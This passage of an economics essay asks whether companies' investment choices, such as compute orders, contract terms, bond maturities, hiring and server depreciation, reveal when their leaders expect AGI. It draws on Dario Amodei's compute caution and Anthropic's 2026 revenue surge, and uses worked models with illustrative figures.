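| Unaffected by AI | None | −32% |
| At risk from AI | 10% yearly chance that its capital becomes worthless | −71% |

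The 40% and 10% figures are invented, and the model builder's result depends especially on the size of the boom. If the builder expected a 60-fold jump instead, it would want about six times as much capital as before, even if it kept only 40% of the earnings. Leaders who expect AGI could therefore have good reason to invest heavily where leaders who expect a more modest boom would cut back.

For companies at risk from AI, low investment can be a sign of strong belief in it. An outsourcing company that expected AI to answer most customer calls within a few years would be foolish to build a new call center. It might spend more on AI subscriptions, but they would probably cost much less than the building. Gandhi and colleagues found that investment fell among companies with workers exposed to generative AI. They interpret the fall as companies waiting, but it could partly reflect such beliefs.

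Some companies belong to more than one group. Alphabet rents out servers and builds its own models, but it also earns a lot from search advertising, which it could lose to AI assistants. If its leaders became more confident that transformative AI was coming, they might want more servers and fewer new offices. Total capex would probably rise, since servers and networking equipment make up most of its infrastructure spending, unless they also expected to lose most of the profits.

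## Why can heavy spending show confidence in scaling but no date for AGI?

Today's servers will have worn out in ten years, so leaders who expect AGI then have much less reason to buy servers for it now than leaders who expect it next year. But both may buy the same servers for ordinary customers.

Suppose a server costs 100 and earns 45 in its first year after running costs. Its earnings then fall by 25% a year, and investors require a return of 15%. Without AGI, the server is worth

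45 / (0.15 + 0.25) = 112.5

so it is worth buying. Now suppose that AGI would triple the server's earnings from the year it arrives.

| Belief | Value of the server | Value if the company scraps it after six years |
|---|---|---|
| No AGI | 112.5 | 104 |
| AGI from the tenth year | 117 | 104 |
| AGI from the third year | 208 | 182 |

Companies with any of these beliefs will pay 100 for the server. AGI arriving in the tenth year adds less than 5 to the server's value, because a server that old would earn only about 3 a year without AGI.

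At a price of 150, only the company that expects AGI in the third year would buy servers. At a price of 100, by Wachter and Wachter's formula, that company would want 2.5 times as many servers as the company that expects no AGI, while the one that expects AGI in the tenth year would want only 6% more than the company that expects none.

If servers are scarce, though, all three companies may end up with the same number of servers at the same price. Even an auction wouldn't reveal when a company expects AGI, because a company that expected no AGI but thought the server would earn 83 in its first year would also pay 208.

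### Scaling without a date

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that he has believed in scaling since 2017, meaning he thinks computing power, data and training time matter far more than clever techniques (*Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*). He also said that models' scores on tasks such as math contests rise with the logarithm of training time, so each equal improvement requires multiplying training time by the same factor.

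To get a date for AGI from this relationship, a leader would also need to know how much computing power AGI requires and how quickly companies will get it. Amodei estimated that the computing power the industry builds roughly triples each year. If the computing power available for training grows at the same rate and AGI needs ten times as much as today's models, AGI is about two years away. If it needs 100,000 times as much, it is more than ten years away. Two leaders could disagree about how much AGI needs and still expect next year's models to be better and attract more customers, which is enough to justify a large order for servers.

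### Why Amodei wouldn't buy $1 trillion of compute

Amodei expects AGI soon. He gave a 90% chance that a "country of geniuses in a data center" would exist within ten years, and roughly even odds that it would take only one to three years. He means AI that has the intellectual abilities of Nobel Prize winners and can use the same computer interfaces as human workers. Yet he told Patel that he couldn't buy $1 trillion a year of computing power for 2027.

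His reasoning starts with Anthropic's revenue, which had grown about tenfold a year and had reached an annual rate of about $10 billion by the start of 2026. Building or reserving a data center takes a year or two, so Anthropic had to decide early in 2026 how much compute it would need at the end of 2027.

| Revenue growth | Annual rate at the end of 2026 | Annual rate at the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
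| Tenfold a year | $100 billion | $1 trillion |
| Fivefold a year | $50 billion | $250 billion |
| Tenfold a year, but a year late | $10 billion | $100 billion |

If Anthropic ordered compute for the scenario in the first row but the second occurred, it would owe four times its revenue. The contracts might run for five years and total $5 trillion. Amodei said "no hedge on earth" could save the company from bankruptcy, even with revenue of $800 billion.

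The $800 billion example somewhat exaggerates the danger. Elsewhere in the interview, Amodei used a simplified model in which $100 billion of compute supports $150 billion of revenue, with half the compute serving customers and half training new models. At that ratio, $1 trillion of revenue requires only about $670 billion of compute, and a company that spent that much could still make a profit on $800 billion of revenue. But if revenue reached only $250 billion, the company would lose more than $400 billion a year.

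Anthropic was still spending heavily. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*, notes that it had announced $50 billion of US data centers the previous November. Amodei said its compute purchases were comparable to those of the biggest players, though somewhat smaller than some.

### Does this caution fit a ten-year forecast better?

Patel thought Amodei's caution would make more sense if Amodei expected slower progress. He argued that an AI able to do everything a Nobel Prize winner can do would be worth trillions of dollars a year, so he would buy $5 trillion of compute to run it. If existing companies were slow to use the AI, it could start its own companies or do AI research. Even on the slow end of Amodei's one-to-three-year forecast, Patel thought Anthropic should want $10 trillion of compute by 2029.

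Amodei mainly replied that revenue might arrive well after the technology. He thought trillions of dollars in revenue could take one or two years to follow, or conceivably as many as five. An AI might discover a cure quickly, but people would still have to test it, manufacture it and get it to patients. He pointed out that getting COVID-19 vaccines to everyone took about a year and a half, even after companies had developed them. Large businesses are also slower than individual programmers to adopt Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, because they must go through legal and security checks.

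This doesn't fully answer the objection, since AI researchers inside Anthropic wouldn't have to wait for customers. Amodei questioned whether buying $1 trillion of compute a year would bring much more benefit than buying $300 billion. Patel replied that it would if a competitor was buying $1 trillion. Amodei agreed there would be some gain but said the competitor might go bankrupt first.

His odds support this reply, because they give an even chance that the geniuses take more than three years and so arrive after February 2029. By then, a company whose $1 trillion contracts began at the end of 2027 would have paid for more than a year of compute without them. A leader can therefore give AGI a 50% chance of arriving within three years and still think that this order would probably ruin the company.

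Amodei also argued that the industry as a whole was building on the scale Patel had in mind. He estimated that it was adding 10–15 gigawatts of compute in 2026 and might add about 100 in 2028 and 300 in 2029. At his rough cost of $10–15 billion per gigawatt a year, the 2028 additions would cost $1–1.5 trillion a year and the 2029 additions $3–4.5 trillion. But these figures were mostly projections, which don't commit any company to spending the money. The industry can also reach such totals without any one company betting its survival on AGI.

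Patel concluded that Amodei's views seemed compatible with a ten-year wait for trillions of dollars in value. Amodei disagreed and said he found it hard to imagine that AI wouldn't bring in trillions in revenue before 2030. This prediction separates him from someone with a ten-year forecast, but Patel was right that a more skeptical executive might have placed the same compute order. That doesn't show that Amodei was exaggerating his beliefs.

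### How much to order when demand is uncertain

Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem, after a seller who has to order newspapers before knowing how many people will want one. The answer depends on two costs:

- *Cu* is the profit the seller loses on each unit that customers want but the seller didn't order.
- *Co* is the loss on each unit that the seller ordered but nobody wants.

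Ordering one more unit gains *Cu* if demand turns out to be higher than the order, and loses *Co* if it doesn't. The seller should therefore keep adding to the order until

probability that demand does not exceed the order = *Cu* / (*Cu* + *Co*)

In Amodei's simplified model, $50 billion of the compute serves customers and brings in $150 billion of revenue, or $3 per dollar, a margin of two thirds. Anthropic therefore loses $2 of profit for each dollar of compute it is short, and $1 for each dollar it has too much. The formula gives 2/(2 + 1), so Anthropic should buy enough compute to meet demand in about 67% of cases.

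For example, suppose a company gives the following odds for the revenue it would earn if it had enough compute. The calculation covers one year and leaves out research and staff costs.

| Possible revenue, $ billions | Probability | Compute needed, $ billions | Profit if it buys 83 | Profit if it buys 333 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 25% | 30 | 7 | −243 |
| 250 | 35% | 83 | 167 | −83 |
| 1,000 | 40% | 333 | 167 | 667 |
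| Average | | | 127 | 177 |

An order of $83 billion would meet demand in only 60% of cases, below the 67% threshold, so the company should buy $333 billion of compute. The larger order raises its average profit by $50 billion but gives it a 60% chance of losing money.

Suppose any such loss would bankrupt the company and destroy $380 billion of future value, equal to Anthropic's valuation in February 2026. The average cost of bankruptcy is 60% of that, or $228 billion, far more than the $50 billion gain. Spreading the $380 billion over the extra $250 billion of compute adds about $1.52 to the cost of each unused dollar, which raises *Co* to 2.52. The formula then gives 44%, so the company should buy only $83 billion of compute.

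The company still sees a 40% chance of $1 trillion in revenue, but it has cut its order by three quarters because of what failure would cost. As long as *Cu* and *Co* stay the same, the order would also be the same if that 40% chance were of $10 trillion, because it depends on how likely demand is to exceed the order, not on the size of the excess.

Both costs are hard to estimate. Running short costs more if customers leave for good, and spare compute costs less if the company can use it for research. If research recovers half the cost of the spare compute, *Co* falls to 0.5 and the formula gives 80%, before counting any cost of bankruptcy.

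Contract terms matter too. Anthropic's first SpaceX contract has a 90-day exit clause, so an unused dollar of yearly compute costs Anthropic only about 25 cents, which would raise the 67% to 89%. But SpaceX can also use the clause, and PitchBook (2026) estimates that an emergency move would then cost Anthropic $3–5 billion.

Cash also makes a large order safer. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand when it published its prospectus in October 2026. That much cash would let a company survive the $83 billion loss in the example, cutting its risk of bankruptcy from 60% to 25%. The smaller order would still be better, but its advantage would fall from $178 billion to $45 billion. So a company that orders more after raising money hasn't necessarily become more optimistic.

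### Anthropic's surprise in 2026

Demand soon far exceeded Anthropic's plans, which covered everything from slow growth to tenfold growth a year, as Amodei explains in CEOInterviews' *Dario Amodei on company growth*. Amodei said in May that revenue and usage had grown at an annualized rate of 80-fold in the first quarter, which means they roughly tripled in three months, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic grew 80-fold in a single quarter*.

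The table compares Anthropic's annualized revenue with steady tenfold growth from $10 billion. The March figure follows from the 80-fold rate. The others come from Fortune (2026), Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) and Ehsan's *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (2026).

| 2026 | Annualized revenue, $ billions | With steady tenfold growth, $ billions |
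|---|---|---|
| End of March | 30 | 18 |
| May | 47 | 26 |
| End of July | More than 65 | 38 |
| End of September | 71 | 56 |
| End of October | 81 | 68 |

Anthropic didn't have enough compute for this growth. In February, Amodei had said that its purchases wouldn't cover full tenfold growth, and by the end of March revenue was 1.7 times what tenfold growth would have produced. Axios' *AI's compute wars* describes outages and usage limits for paying customers. When Anthropic capped usage at peak hours, OpenAI said it would double its own limits. Some users said they were cancelling their Claude subscriptions, although Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that software bugs had also made Claude Code worse.

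In May, Anthropic rented all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data center built by Elon Musk's xAI, with 220,000 chips and 300 megawatts of power. It kept adding to its deals with SpaceX, and by October the deals gave it access to as much as $120.5 billion of compute through 2029 (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

Anthropic's profits also fit Amodei's account. He told Patel that an AI company makes money when it underestimates demand, because customers then use compute that it would otherwise have used for research. In the second quarter, Anthropic reported its first operating profit, $974 million. Forlini reports that the company earned $11.6 billion in revenue and spent $5.6 billion on compute. That is about $2.07 of revenue per dollar of compute, compared with $1.50 in Amodei's simplified model.

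### What one surprise can show

Running short is weak evidence that a forecast was bad. Even if its forecasts are perfect, a company that follows the 67% rule will run short in a third of cases, and one that follows the 44% rule will run short in more than half.

Demand outside the whole planned range is stronger evidence. Suppose one forecaster had given such a surge a 5% chance and another 20%. Someone who had trusted them equally should now think it 80% likely that the second had the better forecast. Anthropic probably underestimated how fast demand could grow, but this is only one outcome.

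The surge also doesn't show that Anthropic should have ordered $1 trillion of compute. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% between the second and third quarters, and its annualized revenue grew by about 14% in October. Both amount to roughly fivefold growth a year, the rate at which Amodei said the order would bankrupt the company. At that pace, annualized revenue would be a little under $500 billion at the end of 2027.

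It's unclear why growth slowed. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, raises the possibility that demand for Anthropic's products is nearing saturation. Mowshowitz points instead to stronger competition and customers' dislike of several Claude models, and expects growth to pick up again. Revenue can also understate demand when compute is short, because it doesn't include what customers would have bought if more had been available.

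The surprise is even weaker evidence about when AGI will arrive. Much of the growth came from companies using Claude to write software, and someone who thought AGI was decades away could have predicted that. Amodei thought AGI might be only a year or two away, yet he bought too little compute for the customers he already had.

By November, Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments had since grown to $900.9 billion, of which it expected to incur $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). The $451.6 billion averages a little over $100 billion a year. At Amodei's ratio of $1.50 of revenue per dollar of compute, Anthropic could support that spending with about $160 billion of revenue a year, twice its October rate. Doubling its revenue wouldn't require AI equivalent to a country of geniuses.

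### When a date does affect the order

The four executives in the next table face the same costs as the company that wanted to avoid bankruptcy, so each follows the 44% rule. All four expect customers to bring in either $1 trillion or $250 billion in late 2027, but they disagree about AGI and about how likely the $1 trillion is.

| When the executive expects AGI | What the executive expects from customers | Chance of $1 trillion in revenue | Compute order |
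|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | They adopt it immediately | 80% | $333 billion |
| 2027 | They take two more years to adopt it | 10% | $83 billion |
| 2040 | They quickly find uses for ordinary AI | 80% | $333 billion |
| 2040 | They adopt ordinary AI at a moderate pace | 10% | $83 billion |

The size of the order depends on how much the executive expects the compute to earn during the contract. Expecting AGI sooner increases the order only if AGI would raise those earnings or if the earlier date changes one of the costs in the formula.

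Using compute for research could reduce the loss from buying too much or increase the loss from buying too little. An executive who thinks AI will soon be able to improve itself may want compute even if no customer will pay for it. If that executive values a dollar of research compute at 90 cents, each excess dollar costs only 10 cents, and the 67% rises to 95%. An executive who expects a rival to build AGI first may also expect to lose more by running short. Expecting AGI could instead reduce spending if it made investors demand higher returns.

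Anthropic kept a lot of its compute for research while customers were running into limits. Kahn reports that in the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development, and $2.4 billion on serving customers. A belief that AGI is close would explain this, but so would ordinary competition. As Amodei told Patel, a company that stopped training new models would fall behind and lose its customers.

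## Which investment choices would separate short from long expectations?

Since executives who disagree about AGI may place the same order for servers, an outsider who wants to know when they expect it has to look for choices on which they would differ. The likelihood ratio measures how much a choice helps:

likelihood ratio = probability of the choice if leaders expect AGI within about three years / probability of the choice if they expect it in fifteen years or more

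An observer starts with odds that a company's leaders have the short expectation, then multiplies those odds by this ratio after seeing the choice. The calculation leaves out leaders whose dates fall in between, to keep the arithmetic simple.

Suppose the observer initially sees a 25% chance (odds of 1 to 3) that a company's leaders have the short expectation. The company then reports very high capex. Fitzgerald counts more than $210 billion of capex at Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. The observer might think that 90% of leaders with the short expectation would spend on this scale, but that 80% of leaders with the long expectation would too, because customers want the capacity. Multiplying the initial odds by the ratio of these two percentages, about 1.1, raises the observer's estimate from 25% to only 27%.

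Suppose the company does something that 40% of leaders with the short expectation would do, but only 10% of the others would. The ratio is 4, so the odds become 4 to 3, and the probability that the company's leaders hold the short expectation rises from 25% to 57%.

| What the observer sees | Probability with short expectation | Probability with long expectation | Ratio | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
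| High capex | 90% | 80% | 1.1 | 27% |
| The rarer choice | 40% | 10% | 4 | 57% |
| The company doesn't make the rarer choice | 60% | 90% | 0.7 | 18% |

A second choice with a ratio of 4 would raise the 57% to 84%, but only if the two choices are independent once we know what the leaders believe. If the company made both because it was short of cash, the second adds very little evidence.

All these probabilities are invented, and nobody has the data to estimate them properly. But some evidence suggests that the ratio for capex is close to 1. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the frontier labs inside Google and Meta together had less than half of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Google says about half of its machine learning compute goes to its cloud business. Outside estimates for mid-2025 are that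 about half of Meta's went to systems that recommend posts and advertisements. Leaders would want to pay for these uses no matter when they expected AGI.

### Candidate choices

The table lists seven choices that look more promising than total capex.

| Choice | With AGI expected in three years | With AGI expected in fifteen years or more | Best innocent explanation | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
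| Paying for delivery a year sooner | Pays far more than a normal year's earnings, if the extra year comes after AGI | Pays a normal year's earnings at most | Customers are waiting | Some contract prices, but not the price of slower delivery |
| Chips or structures | More chips, cheaper buildings | More land and durable buildings | Chip prices, or leased buildings | A rough split at some companies |
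| Contract length and exit rights | Pays for the right to extend at today's price | Pays little for that right | Fear of an ordinary shortage | Total commitments, few of the terms |
| Research with a distant payoff | Postpones it | Continues it | Cash is short | Total research spending, not payoff dates |
| Unrelated businesses | Sells them even at a low price | Sells only at a good price | Cash is short, or the business is weak | Sales, and results for large divisions |
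| Hiring and pay | Trains few beginners, pays heavily for work done now | Trains beginners, spreads pay over years | Better AI tools, or a shortage of experts | Headcount, and press reports of some offers |
| Server lives in the accounts | Could be shorter or longer | Could be shorter or longer | Different replacement plans | Assumed lives and the effect of changes on profit |

How much extra a company should pay for early delivery of a data center depends on which year of operation it gains. Suppose a data center is due to open at the end of 2029, but the builder could finish it a year earlier for a higher price. If its servers would normally earn 45 in the extra year, leaders who expect AGI in the 2040s should pay at most 45 more. Leaders who expect AGI by the end of 2028, and think it would triple what servers earn, should pay up to 135 more. But if the builder could move the opening from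 the end of 2028 to the end of 2027, both groups would gain a year of ordinary earnings. A large premium would then suggest a short expectation only if the leaders thought early compute would help them reach AGI first.

Anthropic's deal for the Colossus data centers is the best public example of a company paying for speed. Epoch AI notes that the yearly price could exceed everything Anthropic spent on compute in 2025, and suggests the price may include a large premium. Rents for AI chips rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. But Anthropic's customers were running into usage limits at the time, so it had a strong commercial reason to hurry.

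The split between spending on chips and on buildings is probably less informative than it looks, because chips need buildings. *Lifespan of AI Chips*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, quotes a McKinsey projection that about 60% of AI infrastructure spending over five years will go to computing hardware, 25% to power and cooling, and 15% to construction. Alphabet's share for servers and networking is similar, at 65%. A building could also become more valuable after AGI, because its owner could keep refilling it with new chips. So it isn't clear that leaders who expect AGI soon should spend less on buildings.

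Contract length is also ambiguous evidence. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that some of Alphabet's commitments extend past 2031. Leaders might sign such contracts because they are planning for an ordinary future, or because they expect AGI and want to secure supplies before prices jump.

The right to extend a contract would reveal more. Suppose a company can buy the right to rent some servers in 2030 at today's rent of 10, and AGI would triple the market rent to 30. Leaders who see a 60% chance of AGI by then should value the right at 12, and those who see a 5% chance should value it at 1. However, if ordinary demand raised rents by 30%, the right would be worth 3 even without AGI, so only a price well above 3 would suggest that leaders expect AGI soon. The right to leave a contract is worth most to a company that fears a slump. Meta's four-year leases at Hyperion let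 it stay or leave, so they would suit leaders with either expectation.

Leaders who expect AGI soon also have a reason to put off slow research. Suppose a ten-year project costs 10 a year, but AI will be able to do all of it for 10 from the fourth year. A company that starts now will spend 30 in the first three years, when it could have waited and bought the whole project for 10. Companies don't publish their research budgets by expected payoff date, so outsiders have only indirect evidence. When Amazon announced its original plan to invest about $200 billion in 2026, it listed robotics and satellites alongside AI and chips. That is slight evidence that its leaders don't expect AGI very soon, although robotics and satellites might both pay off within a few years, and better AI should make robots more useful.

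Selling an unrelated business can be much better evidence, depending on the price. Suppose a business earns 10 a year and buyers, who expect this to continue forever, would pay 100 for it at a discount rate of 10%. Leaders who think AI will destroy the business in three years value it at 25, while those who give it fifteen years value it at 76. At a price of 100, both should sell, so the sale wouldn't tell them apart. At 50, only those who expect three years should sell, unless the company badly needs the cash.

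Meta could use more cash, but it doesn't seem to be cutting back on its other projects. The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026) reports that Meta was still spending heavily on smart glasses and on Reality Labs, its virtual reality division. Leaders who were sure of AGI within three years might have cut these first. But smart glasses may be part of Meta's AI business, since they could be a good way to sell an AI assistant.

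### Hiring and pay

Training beginners is also a long investment. Suppose a new graduate costs a company 150 more than they produce over the first two years, then produces 60 a year more than their pay. The company loses 90 if AI takes over the job after three years, but gains 630 if that happens after fifteen. A company that stopped hiring graduates while still hiring experienced people for the same work would therefore appear to expect AGI soon. But AI tools that already do much of a beginner's work would have the same effect, whatever the company expects about AGI.

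High pay for researchers is easier to observe. Epoch AI recounts that when Meta turned to frontier AI in 2025, Mark Zuckerberg offered top researchers enormous pay packages and hand-delivered soup to some of them. This shows he badly wanted their work, but leaders who expected AGI in 2040 might have made the same offers, because Meta was behind its rivals and very few people had the right experience.

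The timing of pay could reveal more than the amount. A company usually spreads a researcher's shares over several years to discourage them from leaving. Leaders who thought only the next two years mattered would care less about keeping people after that, and might pay more up front. They would also prefer to pay cash if they expected AGI to multiply the share price. Researchers who agreed would ask for shares, though, so the final contract would partly reflect the researchers' beliefs.

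### How long companies say servers last

For accounting purposes, companies assume how long their servers will last, and they publish these assumptions. According to *GPU Depreciation Explained* (Sean, 2026), Alphabet generally assumes six years, Amazon five or six, Meta five to 5.5, and Microsoft two to six.

Leaders who expect rapid progress in AI would not necessarily assume short server lives, because AGI could affect those lives in two opposite ways. Better chips would make old servers obsolete sooner, while a surge in demand for compute could keep even old servers busy. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) distinguishes depreciation from value in use, which is what the company expects a chip to earn, a figure outsiders can't see. A belief in AGI would most directly affect value in use, which could double without changing the server's assumed life.

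Companies can also assume different useful lives for their servers without disagreeing about technology. Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, points out that companies replace similar equipment on different schedules, and that a company that sells its servers early should subtract the resale value from the cost it depreciates. For example, a server that costs 100 and sells for 50 after three years depreciates by 16.7 a year, the same as one that costs 100 and is scrapped after six years. US rules also don't require companies to depreciate each major component separately, so a single assumed life can cover parts that become obsolete at very different speeds.

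The changes in Amazon's estimates of how long its servers will last are more interesting than the differences between its estimates and other companies'. Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes* collects the wording from Amazon's filings. Amazon extended the life of its servers from four years to five in 2022 and to six in 2024. In January 2025, it cut the life of some servers and networking equipment back to five years, citing the faster pace of technology, particularly in AI. The cut reduced that year's profit by $1.0 billion, so Amazon didn't make it to improve its reported results. Amazon also recorded about $920 million of charges related to equipment it had decided to retire early, according to Cooper. These decisions are good evidence that Amazon had come to expect its equipment to become obsolete faster, but someone who expects better chips every year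 can still think AGI is decades away.

On the same day that Amazon shortened these lives, Meta extended the life of most of its servers to 5.5 years, which added $2.59 billion to its 2025 profit. An outsider who took shorter lives as a sign of belief in AGI would conclude that Amazon had come to believe in AGI and that Meta had come to doubt it. David Cahn's impression of the two companies that year was the opposite.

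### Alphabet's hundred-year bond

In February 2026, Alphabet borrowed £1 billion that it doesn't have to repay until 2126. The bond pays a fixed 6.125% a year, according to *Alphabet in Record Inaugural £5.5 Billion and CHF 3.055 Billion Bonds Issuances* (2026), a notice from Alphabet's law firm, Cleary Gottlieb. On the face of it, a company that agrees to repay a debt in 2126 doesn't expect AGI to transform the world by 2029.

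But if AGI would raise interest rates, as Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue, leaders who expect it soon should borrow for as long as possible at a fixed rate. Alphabet also sold a bond that matures in 2029 and pays 4.125%, so borrowing £1 billion for a century instead costs it an extra £20 million a year, or £60 million by 2029. If yields then reached 15%, the century bond would be worth about 41% of its face value, and Alphabet could buy it back for about £410 million, saving £590 million. If yields will either jump like this or stay the same, the century bond saves Alphabet money on average when the chance of a jump is above 60/590, or about 10%.

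This argument explains why a company would borrow for a long time, but not why it would choose a term of a hundred years. The table applies the same jump in yields to the other bonds in the sterling sale.

| Bond matures in | Fixed rate | Value in 2029 of £100 of debt, if yields reach 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 2032 | 4.625% | £76 |
| 2041 | 5.5% | £49 |
| 2058 | 5.875% | £40 |
| 2126 | 6.125% | £41 |

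The bond that matures in 2058 gives Alphabet slightly more protection than the century bond, at a lower interest rate. If yields jumped to 15% in 2029, payments due after 2058 would be worth almost nothing at that point, so a borrower who expected the jump would have no reason to pay extra for another 68 years.

The prediction reverses in some models, where AGI makes safe interest rates fall. If the century bond's yield fell to 2% by 2029, the debt would be worth about £2.8 billion, and Alphabet would have done better to borrow for three years. So leaders who expect AGI soon might want a very long bond, a moderately long one or a short one, depending on what they think AGI will do to interest rates. An observer who doesn't know what they think about rates can't learn much from the bond, and should give it a likelihood ratio close to 1.

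The best explanation for Alphabet's 100-year bond that doesn't involve its expectations about AGI is that investors wanted it. TechRepublic's *Alphabet Launches Rare 100-Year Bond to Fund Massive AI Push* identifies the main buyers as pension funds and insurers, which need income far into the future to cover what they owe. They ordered more than £5.75 billion of the bond, which was expected to raise £750 million, and Alphabet sold £1 billion. The bond was still only about 4% of the almost $32 billion that Alphabet raised in less than 24 hours, a total reported in Bloomberg's *Alphabet Sells Almost $32 Billion Bonds as Tech Races to Fund AI* (2026).

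Alphabet's other borrowing doesn't look like a bet on a jump in interest rates either. In the dollar part of the February sale, bonds maturing in 2046 or later raised 36% of the money, going by the amounts in Cleary Gottlieb's *Alphabet in $20 Billion USD-Denominated Bonds Offering*. In a later $25 billion sale, the share was 40%, according to Davis Polk's *Alphabet $25 billion notes offering*. That sale included $1.25 billion of floating-rate notes, which would become more expensive if rates jumped. *Alphabet raises $25bn in bonds to fund its AI build-out* (Dina, 2026) reports that Alphabet now plans to sell dollar bonds twice a year. Leaders who expected rates to soar by 2029 would have good reason to borrow more now instead of spreading it out. In November, the company sold bonds in Hong Kong and Singapore dollars, with maturities from two to 30 years (EconoTimes, *Alphabet Prices First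 Hong Kong and Singapore Dollar Bond Sales*, 2026). All this fits a company that needs a lot of money and is looking for lenders wherever it can find them.

Alphabet's century bond had lost more than 7% of its value by July, according to *Milestone Alphabet century bond already under pressure* (Lyon, 2026). Alphabet had locked in its rate just before yields rose, but that doesn't show that its leaders foresaw an AI boom. Lyon attributes the bond's fall mainly to the war in Iran, fears of inflation and doubts about the hyperscalers' profits.

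### Better comparisons

Changes in one company's investment are usually better evidence of its leaders' beliefs about AGI than differences between companies. Amazon has warehouses, Microsoft rents many of its buildings and Meta has no large cloud business, so their budgets would differ even if their leaders agreed about AGI. Most of these differences stay the same from one quarter to the next, so they can't explain why a company changes course shortly after news about AI.

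A new model that writes better software might make leaders expect AGI sooner, but it also brings in customers, so a change in spending after its release could have either cause. An observer could separate the two effects by comparing projects inside the company. Suppose that after such a release, a company cancels its ten-year research projects but keeps equally expensive two-year ones. A shortage of cash or a general need to move money into servers would probably have hurt both. Cutting only the ten-year projects is what one would expect if leaders had shortened their timelines.

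The timing of the choice relative to any public forecast also matters. A chief executive who has told recruits and investors that AGI is three years away has a reason to invest as if that were true, whatever they privately believe. In the example with a ratio of 4, only 10% of leaders with the long expectation made the choice. If the wish to look consistent raised that share to 25%, the ratio would drop to 1.6, and the observer's estimate would rise from 25% to 35%, rather than to 57%. A choice made a year before the forecast is less open to this problem, especially if the company never advertised it.

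### What companies could disclose

Rajgopal chose Meta when he tried to reconstruct a company's chip fleet, partly because Meta has said more about its chip numbers than its rivals have, but he still had to rely on assumptions. Investment choices would be much better evidence of what leaders expect if companies made a few regular disclosures. These would have to follow a fixed format, because companies would otherwise tend to publish whatever suited their story.

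- **Use of compute:** how much goes to training frontier models, other research, cloud customers and the company's own products.
- **Price of speed:** what the company paid for early delivery, and what the same capacity would have cost a year later.
- **Contract options:** the dates on which the company can leave or extend its largest contracts, and the price of doing so.
- **Research horizons:** research spending divided by the year in which the company expects it to pay off.
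- **Old forecasts:** the revenue forecasts behind each large investment, with and without AGI, published after a delay of a few years and with their original dates.
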